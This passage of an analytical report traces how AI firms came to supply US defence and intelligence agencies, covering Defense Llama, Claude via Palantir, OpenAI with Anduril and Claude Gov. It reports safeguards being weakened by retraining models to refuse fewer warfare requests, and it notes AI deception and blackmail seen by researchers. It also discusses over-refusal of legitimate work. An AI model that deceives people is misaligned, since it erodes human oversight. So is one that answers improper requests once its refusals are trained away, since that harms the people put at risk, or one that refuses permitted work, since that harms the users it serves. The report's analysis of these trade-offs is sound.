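Amodei considered the objection that a country with nuclear weapons can threaten to use them however capable its enemy's AI is. He answered that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He added that a government might also be able to take over another country through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admitted that these things might prove impossible, but thought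 the stakes were too high to rely on that.

In his later essay, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. The historical evidence for this is mixed. The United States had a vast technological advantage in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still left without winning, partly because its opponents cared more about the outcome. But both gaps were far smaller than the one Amodei describes, in which one side has tens of millions of tireless experts designing weapons and planning campaigns. His claim follows fairly directly from his definition of powerful AI and has little bearing on the models the companies were selling in 2024.

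Leadership in AI may also be shared among more countries than the entente strategy assumes. Chatham House (2026) found that heavy defense spending and investment in AI with both civilian and military uses might help smaller and middle powers catch up. It expected that several centers of AI power might eventually emerge in a more fragmented and security-minded world. Democracies would still have reasons to use AI for defense, but they would be less likely to form a dominant coalition that others feel compelled to join.

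### Whether the models are fit for military use

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, who had criticized OpenAI's rule change in January, objected to supplying governments on different grounds. In October 2024 they published *Mind the Gap* with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. They argued that the policy debate had focused on whether AI might help somebody build a biological or nuclear weapon, and had neglected how armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, where mistakes can kill civilians or escalate a conflict.

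Their argument is about security as much as accuracy. Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of data that include personal information, and have no reliable way to stop that information from helping someone find and target people. Adversaries can use the same widely available models, and connecting one to a military system gives them new ways to attack that system. The three concluded that it might be necessary to keep military AI, and personal data, separate from commercial models altogether. If they are right, OpenAI and Anthropic could make a democracy less safe by supplying it with their models.

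The government did not dispute most of the individual risks. Biden listed poor performance, leaks of training data, deliberate manipulation by foreign states and operators who don't understand a system's limits, and required agencies to manage these dangers through testing, training and oversight. That approach is reasonable for ordinary errors, because an agency can measure how often a model mistranslates documents and decide whether the rate is tolerable. It is less convincing for security. Under the White House framework, an agency that could not see a model's training data had to obtain a sufficient description from the supplier, but a description is unlikely to reveal material that an enemy has planted among billions of web pages.

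The part of the objection about weak performance has become outdated, but the part about control still applies. In 2026, Amodei wrote that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. He also described AI systems as unpredictable, listed deception and blackmail among the behaviors researchers had seen, and called training more an art than a science.

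The objection is also much stronger for some tasks than for others. An army can learn to work with AI by using it on purchasing documents and code, without using it for targeting. Most of the uses that OpenAI named in October 2024 were of this safer kind. But a supplier that justifies its sales by the contest with China will find it hard to limit itself to these uses, because translation and paperwork do not produce military superiority.

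### Who controls the buyer

The argument also assumes that a democratic government will remain democratic in how it uses AI. The 2024 texts gave little support for this assumption. Altman and Amodei wrote mainly about the danger from authoritarian states, and OpenAI relied on its own review process and on the new federal rules.

The framework was an executive document, so a later president could withdraw it, and it gave nobody a right to sue. In June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, NSPM-11. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum had no counterpart to the framework that accompanied Biden's, which set out prohibited uses and minimum safeguards.

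The White House promised in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that national security agencies will never use AI to censor free speech or conduct "unlawful surveillance" of Americans. But Amodei had already explained why a promise to obey the law might not be enough. He wrote that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently it had no practical way to sort through so much material, but AI could transcribe it all and assess how loyal most citizens were.

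Trump also told agencies to make sure that no company could disable, degrade or modify an AI system without prior approval if American forces depend on it. This makes military sense, since soldiers need to know that their software will work during an operation. It also means that a supplier that discovers an abuse cannot switch its model off without approval.

The best reply to the objection is that companies have no better claim to be in charge. In the White House's account, soldiers answer to an elected president, who answers to the people, and a company veto would interrupt that accountability. OpenAI conceded in its principles for national security work that it "is not elected." Amodei went further and counted AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. Chatham House warned that ties between AI firms and defense agencies could create a powerful "tech-military complex,"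 which would be a problem even if both sides obeyed the law.

Both companies have since revised the argument to include limits on government buyers. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) still holds that democracies should be able to use AI to protect people, but adds that they must do so in ways that reinforce democratic accountability. OpenAI has also offered to help the bodies that oversee the agencies. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that work at machine speed. The offer is sensible, though it leaves the overseers dependent on help from a company whose products they are supposed to scrutinize.

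Amodei now says that democracies should arm themselves with AI "carefully and within limits." He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and treat fully autonomous weapons with great caution. In his later essay, he asked for laws that would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from getting around privacy protections by buying bulk data. He also suggested that a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. These proposals would do more to secure democratic control than anything in the 2024 texts, but he made them more than a year after Anthropic began supplying intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir.

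## November 2024 to February 2025: partnerships with Palantir, Anduril and others

Within four months of Biden's memorandum, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced ways for the US military to use their models through other companies, and Google had withdrawn its promise not to build weapons. The partners contributed accredited hosting, existing contracts and software that officers already used. But working through partners also made it harder to tell whose rules applied and who would notice if somebody broke them.

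The table lists the main arrangements. Scale AI prepares training data and adapts models for particular customers. Anduril makes military drones, interceptors and the software that connects them.

| | Llama through Scale AI | Claude through Palantir | OpenAI's models through Anduril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Government environments, on Scale's platform | Palantir's IL6 environment, supported by Amazon | Not public |
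| Software the user works in | Donovan | AI Platform (AIP) | Lattice |
| Customers | US military and intelligence agencies | US defense and intelligence agencies | US and allied forces |
| AI company's rules | Meta's usage policy, with an exception for national security work | Anthropic's usage policy, with exceptions for selected agencies | OpenAI's usage policy, and a promise to work only on drone defense |

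### Meta opens Llama to US defense users

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download them and run the models on their own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of GPT-4 and Claude on servers that they or a cloud partner controlled. Llama's users still had to accept Meta's usage policy, which prohibited military use, according to NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors*.

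On November 4, 2024, Meta exempted US agencies and their contractors from its ban on using Llama for defense and national security (Nick Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). Meta gave the same permission in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the countries with which the United States shares the most intelligence, but kept the ban for everyone else.

That ban was weak. Three days earlier, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report published in Daily Maverick, had reported that research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army used Llama to build a tool with potential military applications. Meta could not take back weights it had already published, so its policy restrained American contractors, who faced legal and reputational risks, much more than it restrained the Chinese army. This is a good argument for the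 exception, although Clegg did not mention the Chinese tool in his announcement.

Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partners. Some had routine uses in mind. Oracle was building a system to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin (2024) put Llama into a document-analysis tool that runs on its own premises, and also used it to write code. Amazon and Microsoft hosted the model on their secure clouds, while IBM offered it to agencies that wanted to run it in their own data centers. In that last case, Meta only supplies the weights and can't see what anyone asks the model or switch it off.

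Scale AI's version was more obviously military. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) introduced a model that the company had adapted from Llama 3 for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. A later company product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, also lists target analysis. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, a Marine reservist who ran the company's federal work, explained that the company adapted the model because ordinary models refused questions about warfare, even on secure networks with approved users. He said an officer who is advised to seek a diplomatic solution during an exercise will slam the laptop closed.

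Scale's engineers reduced these refusals by training the model further on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. They then trained it on examples of the answers they preferred, drawing on the intelligence agencies' style guides to make it sound less like social media.

In the demonstration, Tadross asked which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure near a civilian building. Another company's model returned an apology and a suggestion to look elsewhere. Defense Llama gave a long answer that covered the target's hardness, its distance from civilians and the time available. It also answered a question about Iranian tactics that the other model refused to answer. The demonstration was good evidence that Scale had removed the refusals, but it did little to show whether the advice was good. A trained planner already knows that distance from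 civilians matters, and would need the model to choose the right munition.

This was possible without Meta's engineers because anyone who has a model's open weights can retrain it. Claude's weights are not open, so an agency that wanted Claude to refuse less would have to persuade Anthropic to change the model.

The work had again begun before the public rule changed. Tadross said that staff at some combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations, were already using Defense Llama on the day Meta announced its exception. Scale had been working on it for much of the year and described it as a collaboration with Meta. Meta had probably given permission privately some time before the announcement, much as OpenAI had begun its DARPA work before dropping its own ban. The Reuters report may have affected when Meta announced the exception, but it can't have prompted Defense Llama,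 which was already finished.

Clegg's main argument was about competition between states. He expected a global standard for open models to emerge, as happened with the Linux and Android operating systems, and wanted it to be American rather than Chinese. This is a reasonable argument for publishing Llama but a weaker one for letting the Pentagon use it, because a software firm in Brazil, for example, will choose between American and Chinese models on price and quality, whatever the US Army uses. Whether or not the argument holds, having many government partners would help Meta's standing in Washington. Clegg also left the ethics largely to governments, writing that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully.

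### Claude inside Palantir's software

On November 7, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform. An agency typically uses Palantir's software to bring together records from databases that don't otherwise connect, and AIP lets its staff apply a language model to them. According to the joint release from Palantir, the chain works as follows:

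1. Amazon provides the underlying cloud and SageMaker, its accredited service for running AI models.
2. Palantir operates an environment on that cloud with IL6 accreditation, so it can hold data up to Secret.
3. Claude runs in that environment, and AIP connects it to the agency's data.
4. The analyst works in AIP, reads what Claude produces and decides what to do with it.

Suppose an analyst has 3,000 shipping records and wants to know which vessels changed their names after visiting a certain port. She types the question into AIP, which passes the relevant records to Claude. Claude returns a list with a short explanation, and she checks it against the original records. She doesn't need to open an Anthropic product, and her agency may have no contract with Anthropic.

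The companies said Claude would process large amounts of complex data, spot patterns and trends, help review and prepare documents, and help officials make better-informed decisions "in time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities." The last use covers a wide range of situations. An official with a week to study a report keeps real authority over the decision, but that authority is mostly nominal if the official has two minutes and reads only Claude's summary.

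As evidence that the arrangement would work, Palantir cited an American insurer that had automated much of its underwriting with 78 AI agents built with AIP and Claude, cutting a two-week process to three hours. The example supports the claim about speed better than the claim about better decisions, because underwriters work with forms that customers fill in more or less honestly, while intelligence analysts work with material that other people are trying to hide or fake.

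Anthropic gained a way around the slow approvals that keep new suppliers off classified networks. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies experienced in government contracting had an advantage as Washington hurried to adopt AI. Palantir called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. But it depended little on Anthropic, because it had been offering OpenAI's GPT-4 with Microsoft since August and was also one of Meta's Llama partners. An agency that disliked one supplier's rules could therefore look for another model without leaving Palantir.

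Anthropic's usage policy applied to this work, along with the exceptions it had written in June for selected agencies. Anthropic can watch for misuse on its own website, but enforcement is harder on a classified network, where it depends heavily on Palantir and the agency for information about what people are doing. By the following year Anthropic was describing Claude as integrated into "mission workflows on classified networks," which could describe almost any use. In 2026 the wartime use of Claude through Palantir became part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

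AI safety supporters criticized the deal, including some who had favored Anthropic because it presented itself as the more careful company. Palantir helps governments find patterns in data about people, which is close to the tracking that Anthropic's policy restricts. Some also worried that income from the agencies could make Anthropic slower to turn them down and help pay for the faster development that Tegmark had attacked a few weeks earlier.

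In the release, Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said the company was proud to bring responsible AI to classified environments. That was a sales pitch and didn't address the objection. Amodei's case for a democratic lead in AI suggests a better reply, that a company which approves exceptions one agency at a time may be a safer supplier than one that asks fewer questions. The strength of that reply depends on Anthropic's willingness to lose the customer, which nobody could judge in 2024.

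Three AI companies made defense announcements in four days. DefenseScoop reported that one of them, OpenAI, had announced a first, limited deal on November 4 for the Pentagon to use ChatGPT Enterprise on unclassified systems. None of the companies could have arranged its deal in response to the others that week, although the timing looks like a race. Less than two weeks earlier, Biden had told agencies to buy AI faster, which gave every supplier the same reason to announce what it had ready.

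### OpenAI and Anduril's drone defenses

On December 4, OpenAI partnered with Anduril to work on defenses against drones. It was OpenAI's first partnership with a commercial weapons maker, according to *OpenAI enters Silicon Valley's hot new biz* (Somerville and Seetharaman, 2024).

Albon (2024) noted that US and allied forces had faced armed drones in the Middle East and Ukraine, and that attacks by Iran-backed groups on Red Sea shipping had affected 65 countries. Anduril (2024) described the work as improving the ability to "detect, assess and respond" to aerial threats in real time.

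Radars, cameras and radio receivers around a base first detect objects in the air, and software then combines their readings into a single track for each object. Small drones are hard to identify because they can look much like birds on radar.

Assessment means working out what the object is, whose it is, where it is heading and what it could hit. This has to happen quickly, because a drone flying at 50 meters per second that radar first detects 5 kilometers away will arrive in 100 seconds. If five come from different directions, the operator must also decide which to deal with first.

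Defenders may jam the drone's radio link, fire at it, send up an interceptor or leave it alone. Anduril sells its own interceptor, Roadrunner, and Albon reported that the company had a $250 million contract to deliver 500 of them to an unnamed Pentagon customer.

The companies mostly placed OpenAI's models in the middle of this sequence. They would explore using the models to combine urgent data, reduce the burden on operators and give them a clearer picture of the situation. In Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024), an Anduril spokesperson said that adding OpenAI's tools to Lattice would help operators assess threats faster and more accurately. Smaller specialized software is quicker at recognizing a drone on radar, but a language model is more useful for combining a radar track with flight plans, weather and an intelligence warning, then telling an operator in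 plain English why one of the five tracks matters most.

Anduril said OpenAI's models would train on its own library of data about drone threats and operations. It did not explain the training method or say who would keep the resulting models. The deal was more than a software license because OpenAI was helping to adapt its technology to a military task, using a weapons maker's data.

Neither company disclosed the financial terms or any funding behind the agreement. The Pentagon was probably the eventual paying customer. That week, CDAO had awarded Anduril $100 million over three years to expand Lattice Mesh, which distributes battlefield data. Defense One suggested the partnership might be connected to that contract.

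The announcement relied heavily on competition with China to justify the project. Anduril called the moment pivotal in an accelerating race between the United States and China, and The Washington Times (2024) quoted its post on X, "America needs to win." But stopping a cheap drone launched by an Iran-backed militia does little to decide who leads the world in AI. Protecting soldiers was reason enough for the project. Invoking China made a narrow engineering agreement sound like part of a national effort, which suited two companies that hoped to sell the government much more.

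Neither OpenAI nor Anduril appears to have published results from their partnership. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the Army had selected Anduril in a competition for counter-drone fire control. OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025) records successful live-fire interceptions with Lattice. The selection and the interceptions are evidence that Lattice works, but not that OpenAI's models contributed to it.

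### Whether the work can stay defensive

OpenAI and Anduril called the project defensive because it would protect people from drones. Somerville and Seetharaman reported that Anduril would not use OpenAI's technology with its other weapons systems. An OpenAI spokesperson said the partnership was consistent with the company's policies, according to Futurism.

OpenAI's position fits awkwardly with the wording of its January policy, which told users not to harm others and gave using weapons and destroying property as examples. An interceptor that blows up a drone is a weapon destroying property. The position makes sense only if the rule has an unwritten exception for self-defense, or if using a model to inform the person firing a weapon doesn't count as using the model to help fire it. The second reading would also permit much of the work on offensive targeting.

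OpenAI employees immediately raised concerns about the deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarized internal messages that The Washington Post had reviewed. Employees doubted that the company could limit the technology to defending against drone attacks, and asked how it would prevent its use against crewed aircraft. One accused the company of downplaying what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer. Another worried about OpenAI's reputation, while some supported the deal.

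Executives replied that the work was solely defensive and that democratically elected governments needed access to the best technology, since authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. The executives' second argument fits poorly with the first, because the need to keep up with authoritarian armies is also a reason to help with offensive weapons.

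The deal also had outside supporters. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discussed it in a Washington Post article, which CSET lists as *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024).

The employees' question about manned aircraft is partly technical. The skills a model uses to explain why a track looks like an attack drone would also help it explain why another looks like a helicopter. Anduril could choose to restrict the model to small unmanned aircraft, but it could lift that restriction without developing new technology.

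Lattice creates a further problem because its purpose is to share data. For example, an OpenAI model could help identify a hostile drone near a base, which the crew then shoots down. The same information could travel across the network to another unit, which traces the flight back to a farmhouse and bombs it. OpenAI's technology would have contributed to an air strike even though nobody had connected it to another weapon. Preventing this would mean keeping the model's output away from the rest of the network, which would remove much of Lattice's value.

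A contract could still help by requiring Anduril to show the model's conclusions only to the crew defending the base and to keep logs for OpenAI to inspect. These measures could last as long as both companies and the Pentagon wanted them to. The December announcement promised "robust oversight" and protocols based on technical knowledge, but gave no details of either.

OpenAI's later work suggests that it did not keep "defensive" use as a general limit. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* reported that OpenAI had partnered with two companies competing to build voice-controlled drone swarms for the Pentagon. People familiar with the plan said that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or choose targets. A swarm can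 attack as easily as it can defend, so OpenAI was now limiting the model's task rather than the purpose of the whole system.

That is probably a better line, because an engineer can check what a model's output connects to, while whether a use is "defensive" depends on what a commander intends at the time. It isn't a complete safeguard, since a mistranslated order could still send drones to the wrong place. The Decoder reported that several defense officials were uneasy about generative AI in weapons platforms and wanted to limit it to translating commands. Later that month, Altman told employees that OpenAI would also limit a new Pentagon agreement to cloud systems, according to Fortune (2026). That limit would rule out running its models aboard drones.

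### Google drops its pledges

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges it had made after the Maven protests. These were two of four "applications we will not pursue," along with technologies likely to cause overall harm and uses that broke international law and human rights principles. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the whole list was still on the site on January 30.

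Google didn't announce a military contract with the change. The pledges it gave up differed from OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies because they limited what Google itself would design or deploy, whoever the customer was.

James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and international bodies had published common standards for it, so companies no longer had to work out every principle themselves. There was also a "global competition" for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies that shared democratic values should work with governments to support national security.

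The argument about democracies explains why Google had to drop these particular promises, and it is nearly the same as the argument OpenAI had made in October. The first two reasons explain only why Google might revise a seven-year-old document, since a general-purpose company can still refuse to build weapons.

Google replaced the list with a commitment to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each piece of work substantially outweighed the risks. It would also consider whether a customer needed custom research or only widely available technology. Under the old principles, an employee who opposed building software that picks targets for missiles could object that Google had promised not to do this. Now she has to argue that the benefits don't substantially outweigh the risks, against managers who may know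 more about the contract and stand to gain from it.

Google declined to answer specific questions from Tiku and De Vynck about its policies on weapons and surveillance. A former member of Google's ethical AI staff predicted in Common Dreams' *'Corporate War Machine'* that the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people directly. Two weeks later, members of Congress wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai, complaining that the revision raised "more questions than answers" and asking for written replies (published by Senator Markey's office, 2025).

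Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Google may well have expected a warmer reception under Trump. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all moved into defense work while Biden was president, and by February Google's published principles were an obstacle its rivals didn't have.

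Protest inside Google grew slowly and had less effect than in 2018. About 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union in 2025, partly because Google had deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance, according to Tech Edition's *DeepMind team in London seeks to unionise over AI concerns*. By May 2026 they were asking Google to recognize that union and Unite on behalf of around 1,000 staff. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the company to restore the pledge and stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI.

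Google refused to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, Britain's workplace conciliation service, as Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported. The employees could still seek recognition through a legal process. Even if they win recognition, British law would by default require Google to negotiate with them only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could refuse to discuss weapons.

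## January to July 2025: model versions made only for government

In 2024, intelligence agencies gained access through Palantir to Claude 3 and 3.5, which businesses also used. In the first seven months of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each announced a product only for government customers. Despite the similar names, ChatGPT Gov was an ordinary model in a new hosting environment, while Claude Gov was a model that Anthropic had trained to behave differently.

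### What can change in a government version

A government-only version can differ from the public one in where it runs, what data it may handle and how it behaves, and different people control each of these.

Engineers can move a model from its maker's servers to a cloud that the agency controls, or to a government computer. The agency then keeps control of its data, but a model with the same weights will give much the same answers wherever it runs.

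Government security officials decide what data a system may hold. Their approval doesn't change how the model was trained, so a model on a network approved for Secret data may still refuse to read a Secret document.

To change how a closed model such as Claude or GPT-4o behaves, its developer normally has to train it further or alter the filters that screen requests and answers. These changes matter more to people outside government than hosting and data approvals, which mainly protect the government's secrets, because they affect what officials can do with the model.

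| | Where it runs | Data it may handle | Model's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | The agency's own Microsoft Azure cloud | Sensitive unclassified data, if the agency approves | No announced change |
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | Venado, a government supercomputer | Classified research data | No announced change |
| Claude Gov | Classified networks, through partners' platforms | Classified data, reportedly up to Top Secret | Fewer refusals, and better performance on intelligence work |
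| Grok for Government, at launch | Classified environments "soon" | No classified data yet | Commercial Grok 4, with custom models promised |

### ChatGPT Gov

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov on January 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), agencies would install and run the product in their own Azure clouds. Employees would get GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, and many of the features of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. They could upload files, share conversations with colleagues and build custom chatbots.

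The main benefit of ChatGPT Gov was that agencies could more easily meet their own security requirements by hosting it themselves. These requirements included IL5, FedRAMP High, the FBI's rules for criminal justice data and the export rules for weapons data. OpenAI expected self-hosting to speed up approvals for sensitive nonpublic information. While OpenAI worked toward FedRAMP authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise, agencies could use ChatGPT Gov and build on Microsoft's approvals.

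OpenAI announced no change to the model, and its usual usage policies applied. Government users could expect the same answers and refusals as commercial customers.

Government employees were already using ChatGPT. OpenAI counted more than 90,000 users in over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies, who had sent more than 18 million messages since 2024. That is light use, about 200 messages per user in roughly a year. OpenAI's military example was also modest, with the Air Force Research Laboratory using ChatGPT Enterprise for administrative work, basic coding and AI education.

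### OpenAI's reasoning model at Los Alamos

Two days later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US National Laboratories, the Energy Department's research centers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons, would share Venado.

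By August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network as planned and was running o3, a newer model, on it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory's director called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

The Venado deployment changed hosting much more than ChatGPT Gov had. For o3 to run on Venado's own chips, OpenAI must have allowed the model's weights onto a machine it did not control. OpenAI had hired a former NSA director to help protect weights of this kind. The data also changed, from sensitive unclassified files to classified research. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory announced any change in how the model behaved.

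OpenAI relied on people for oversight, promising "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and advice on AI safety from researchers with security clearances. It described the nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide.

The laboratory's list of uses included studying how plutonium ages. Warheads have plutonium cores, so this research helps the government judge whether old weapons will still work. OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from developing or using weapons, but maintaining existing ones is not clearly either. Case-by-case review could handle this sensibly, but outsiders would have no way of knowing the outcome.

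In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026), OpenAI explained that it had held back from a classified contract because it did not feel its safeguards were ready, although o3 had by then been on a classified network for about six months. The two can be reconciled, since OpenAI was writing about the Pentagon, and a shared machine for scientists at three laboratories is a much smaller risk than a service for the whole military.

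### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in early June 2025. The Pentagon had already been using it through partners' platforms since March, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government. Only customers working in classified environments could use it. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that it could run at the Top Secret level (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

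In Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company listed four improvements, which it had developed from agencies' feedback:

- The models "refuse less when engaging with classified information."
- They better understand documents in intelligence and defense contexts.
- They are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
- They are better at interpreting complex cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis.

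Three of these changes improve the model's skills. An analyst who reads intercepted messages in a regional dialect needs a model that can translate it, and few people would object to a better translation. The change in refusals instead affects which requests the model will accept.

Anthropic later described that change more broadly in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). It wrote that Claude Gov was less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited for civilians, and gave military operations and threat analysis as examples alongside classified documents. Anthropic was reassuring the public about safety in 2025, whereas in the complaint it was showing a judge how far it had gone to accommodate the military. The two descriptions are compatible, but a reader of the announcement alone might have thought that the model had only become less likely to refuse to work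 with classified documents.

Anthropic also said in the announcement that Claude Gov had undergone the "same rigorous safety testing" as other Claude models, but gave no results. The phrase doesn't specify what counted as a pass. The same test of whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent can be used for Claude Gov and other Claude models, but the pass mark for how often a model refuses requests about military operations has to differ, because Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse fewer of them.

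Anthropic adapted its written rules as well as the model. In June 2024, its exceptions for selected agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis but left the ban on malicious cyber operations in place. The court found that by January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's partner platforms also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

Of the four products, Claude Gov is the best evidence that a company would work to win national security business. OpenAI made ChatGPT Gov by repackaging what it already had, while Anthropic trained a separate model for a small group of customers, which makes commercial sense only if it expected much more business from them.

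### Grok for Government

xAI announced its product on July 14, 2025, together with its Pentagon contract. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* quoted the original name, "Grok For Government," though the page published by xAI (2025) now calls it "xAI For Government."

xAI's government offering was mostly a new label for existing products. Agencies could buy Grok 4, then xAI's most advanced model, with its search and other tools, all of which xAI described as commercial. The changes specific to government were still to come. xAI promised custom models for national security and science, engineers with security clearances, and models "soon available" in classified environments. It did not mention refusals or safety testing.

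The Pentagon was slow to offer Grok for Government widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*, reported that the department announced on August 31, 2026, that it was adding Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT, to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. Staff may use both for sensitive but unclassified work (IL5), such as market research and managing supplies. Google's Gemini had been on the platform since it opened in December 2025, and Claude was absent because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

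### One classified report, two models

Suppose an analyst has a Secret report on another country's nerve agent program. She wants a model to summarize how far the program has progressed and point out gaps in the evidence. Typing the report into a public website would be a security breach, but her agency has two models on its classified network, an unmodified commercial one and a government version.

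The commercial model may decline because of the report's classification markings or its subject. Consumer versions of Claude are trained to flag and avoid classified information, as The Verge explained in *Anthropic launches new Claude service for military and intelligence use*. That is sensible on a public website, where somebody who pastes in a Secret report may well be handling a leak and the model can't check anyone's clearance. The report also names chemicals and equipment, which may trigger safeguards against helping people make chemical weapons, even though the analyst wants to help stop a program.

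On this network, both refusals would be mistakes, because the analyst is allowed to read the report and assessing weapons programs is her job. A government version trained to expect classified documents would give her the summary, so refusing less is an improvement for this request.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, had a similar problem in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The judge found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly.

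Now suppose a colleague with the same clearance opens the same report and asks the model to fill in the missing steps of the recipe. The colleague may have a legitimate reason, such as estimating how close the other country is to success, but someone could steal or misuse the resulting instructions. The commercial model would probably refuse. If the government version has learned to assume that anything on this network is authorized, it will answer, and the agency will have lost that protection.

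A count of refusals alone can't distinguish these cases. Suppose staff send 1,000 requests, 20 of them improper, and the commercial model refuses 100, including all 20 improper ones.

| | Legitimate requests refused (of 980) | Improper requests refused (of 20) | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Government version A | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Government version B | 16 | 4 | 20 |

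Versions A and B both refuse 2 percent of requests. Version A has learned to tell proper requests from improper ones, while version B has become a fifth as likely to refuse any request and now answers 16 improper ones. An agency that asked only for a low refusal rate could receive either version.

The agency also vets its staff, and it can keep logs and prosecute people who abuse its systems. These measures mostly deter misuse or catch it afterward, whereas a refusal stops it at the time. They are also weakest when the agency itself wants something improper, because the people reading the logs work for the agency.

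Refusals matter more with Claude Gov than on the commercial service because the model's training is the only one of Anthropic's own safeguards that can stop a request when it arrives. On the commercial service, Anthropic also runs software that looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. According to the court, the software for Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is a contract that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

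When OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks in February 2026, it set itself apart from other laboratories, which it said had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. It promised not to supply "guardrails off" models and to run its own safety filters in the cloud to check that the Pentagon respected its published red lines. The criticism partly applies to Claude Gov, which has no filter that can block a request, but "removed" would be an exaggeration because Claude Gov still has safety training.

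### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, documents from a lawsuit cast doubt on whether OpenAI had always taken that position. The Intercept had sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act for its contracts with AI companies. One document, an updated version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract numbered P00003, required the company to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models," defined as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates." The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* found no explanation of which requests the models should stop refusing.

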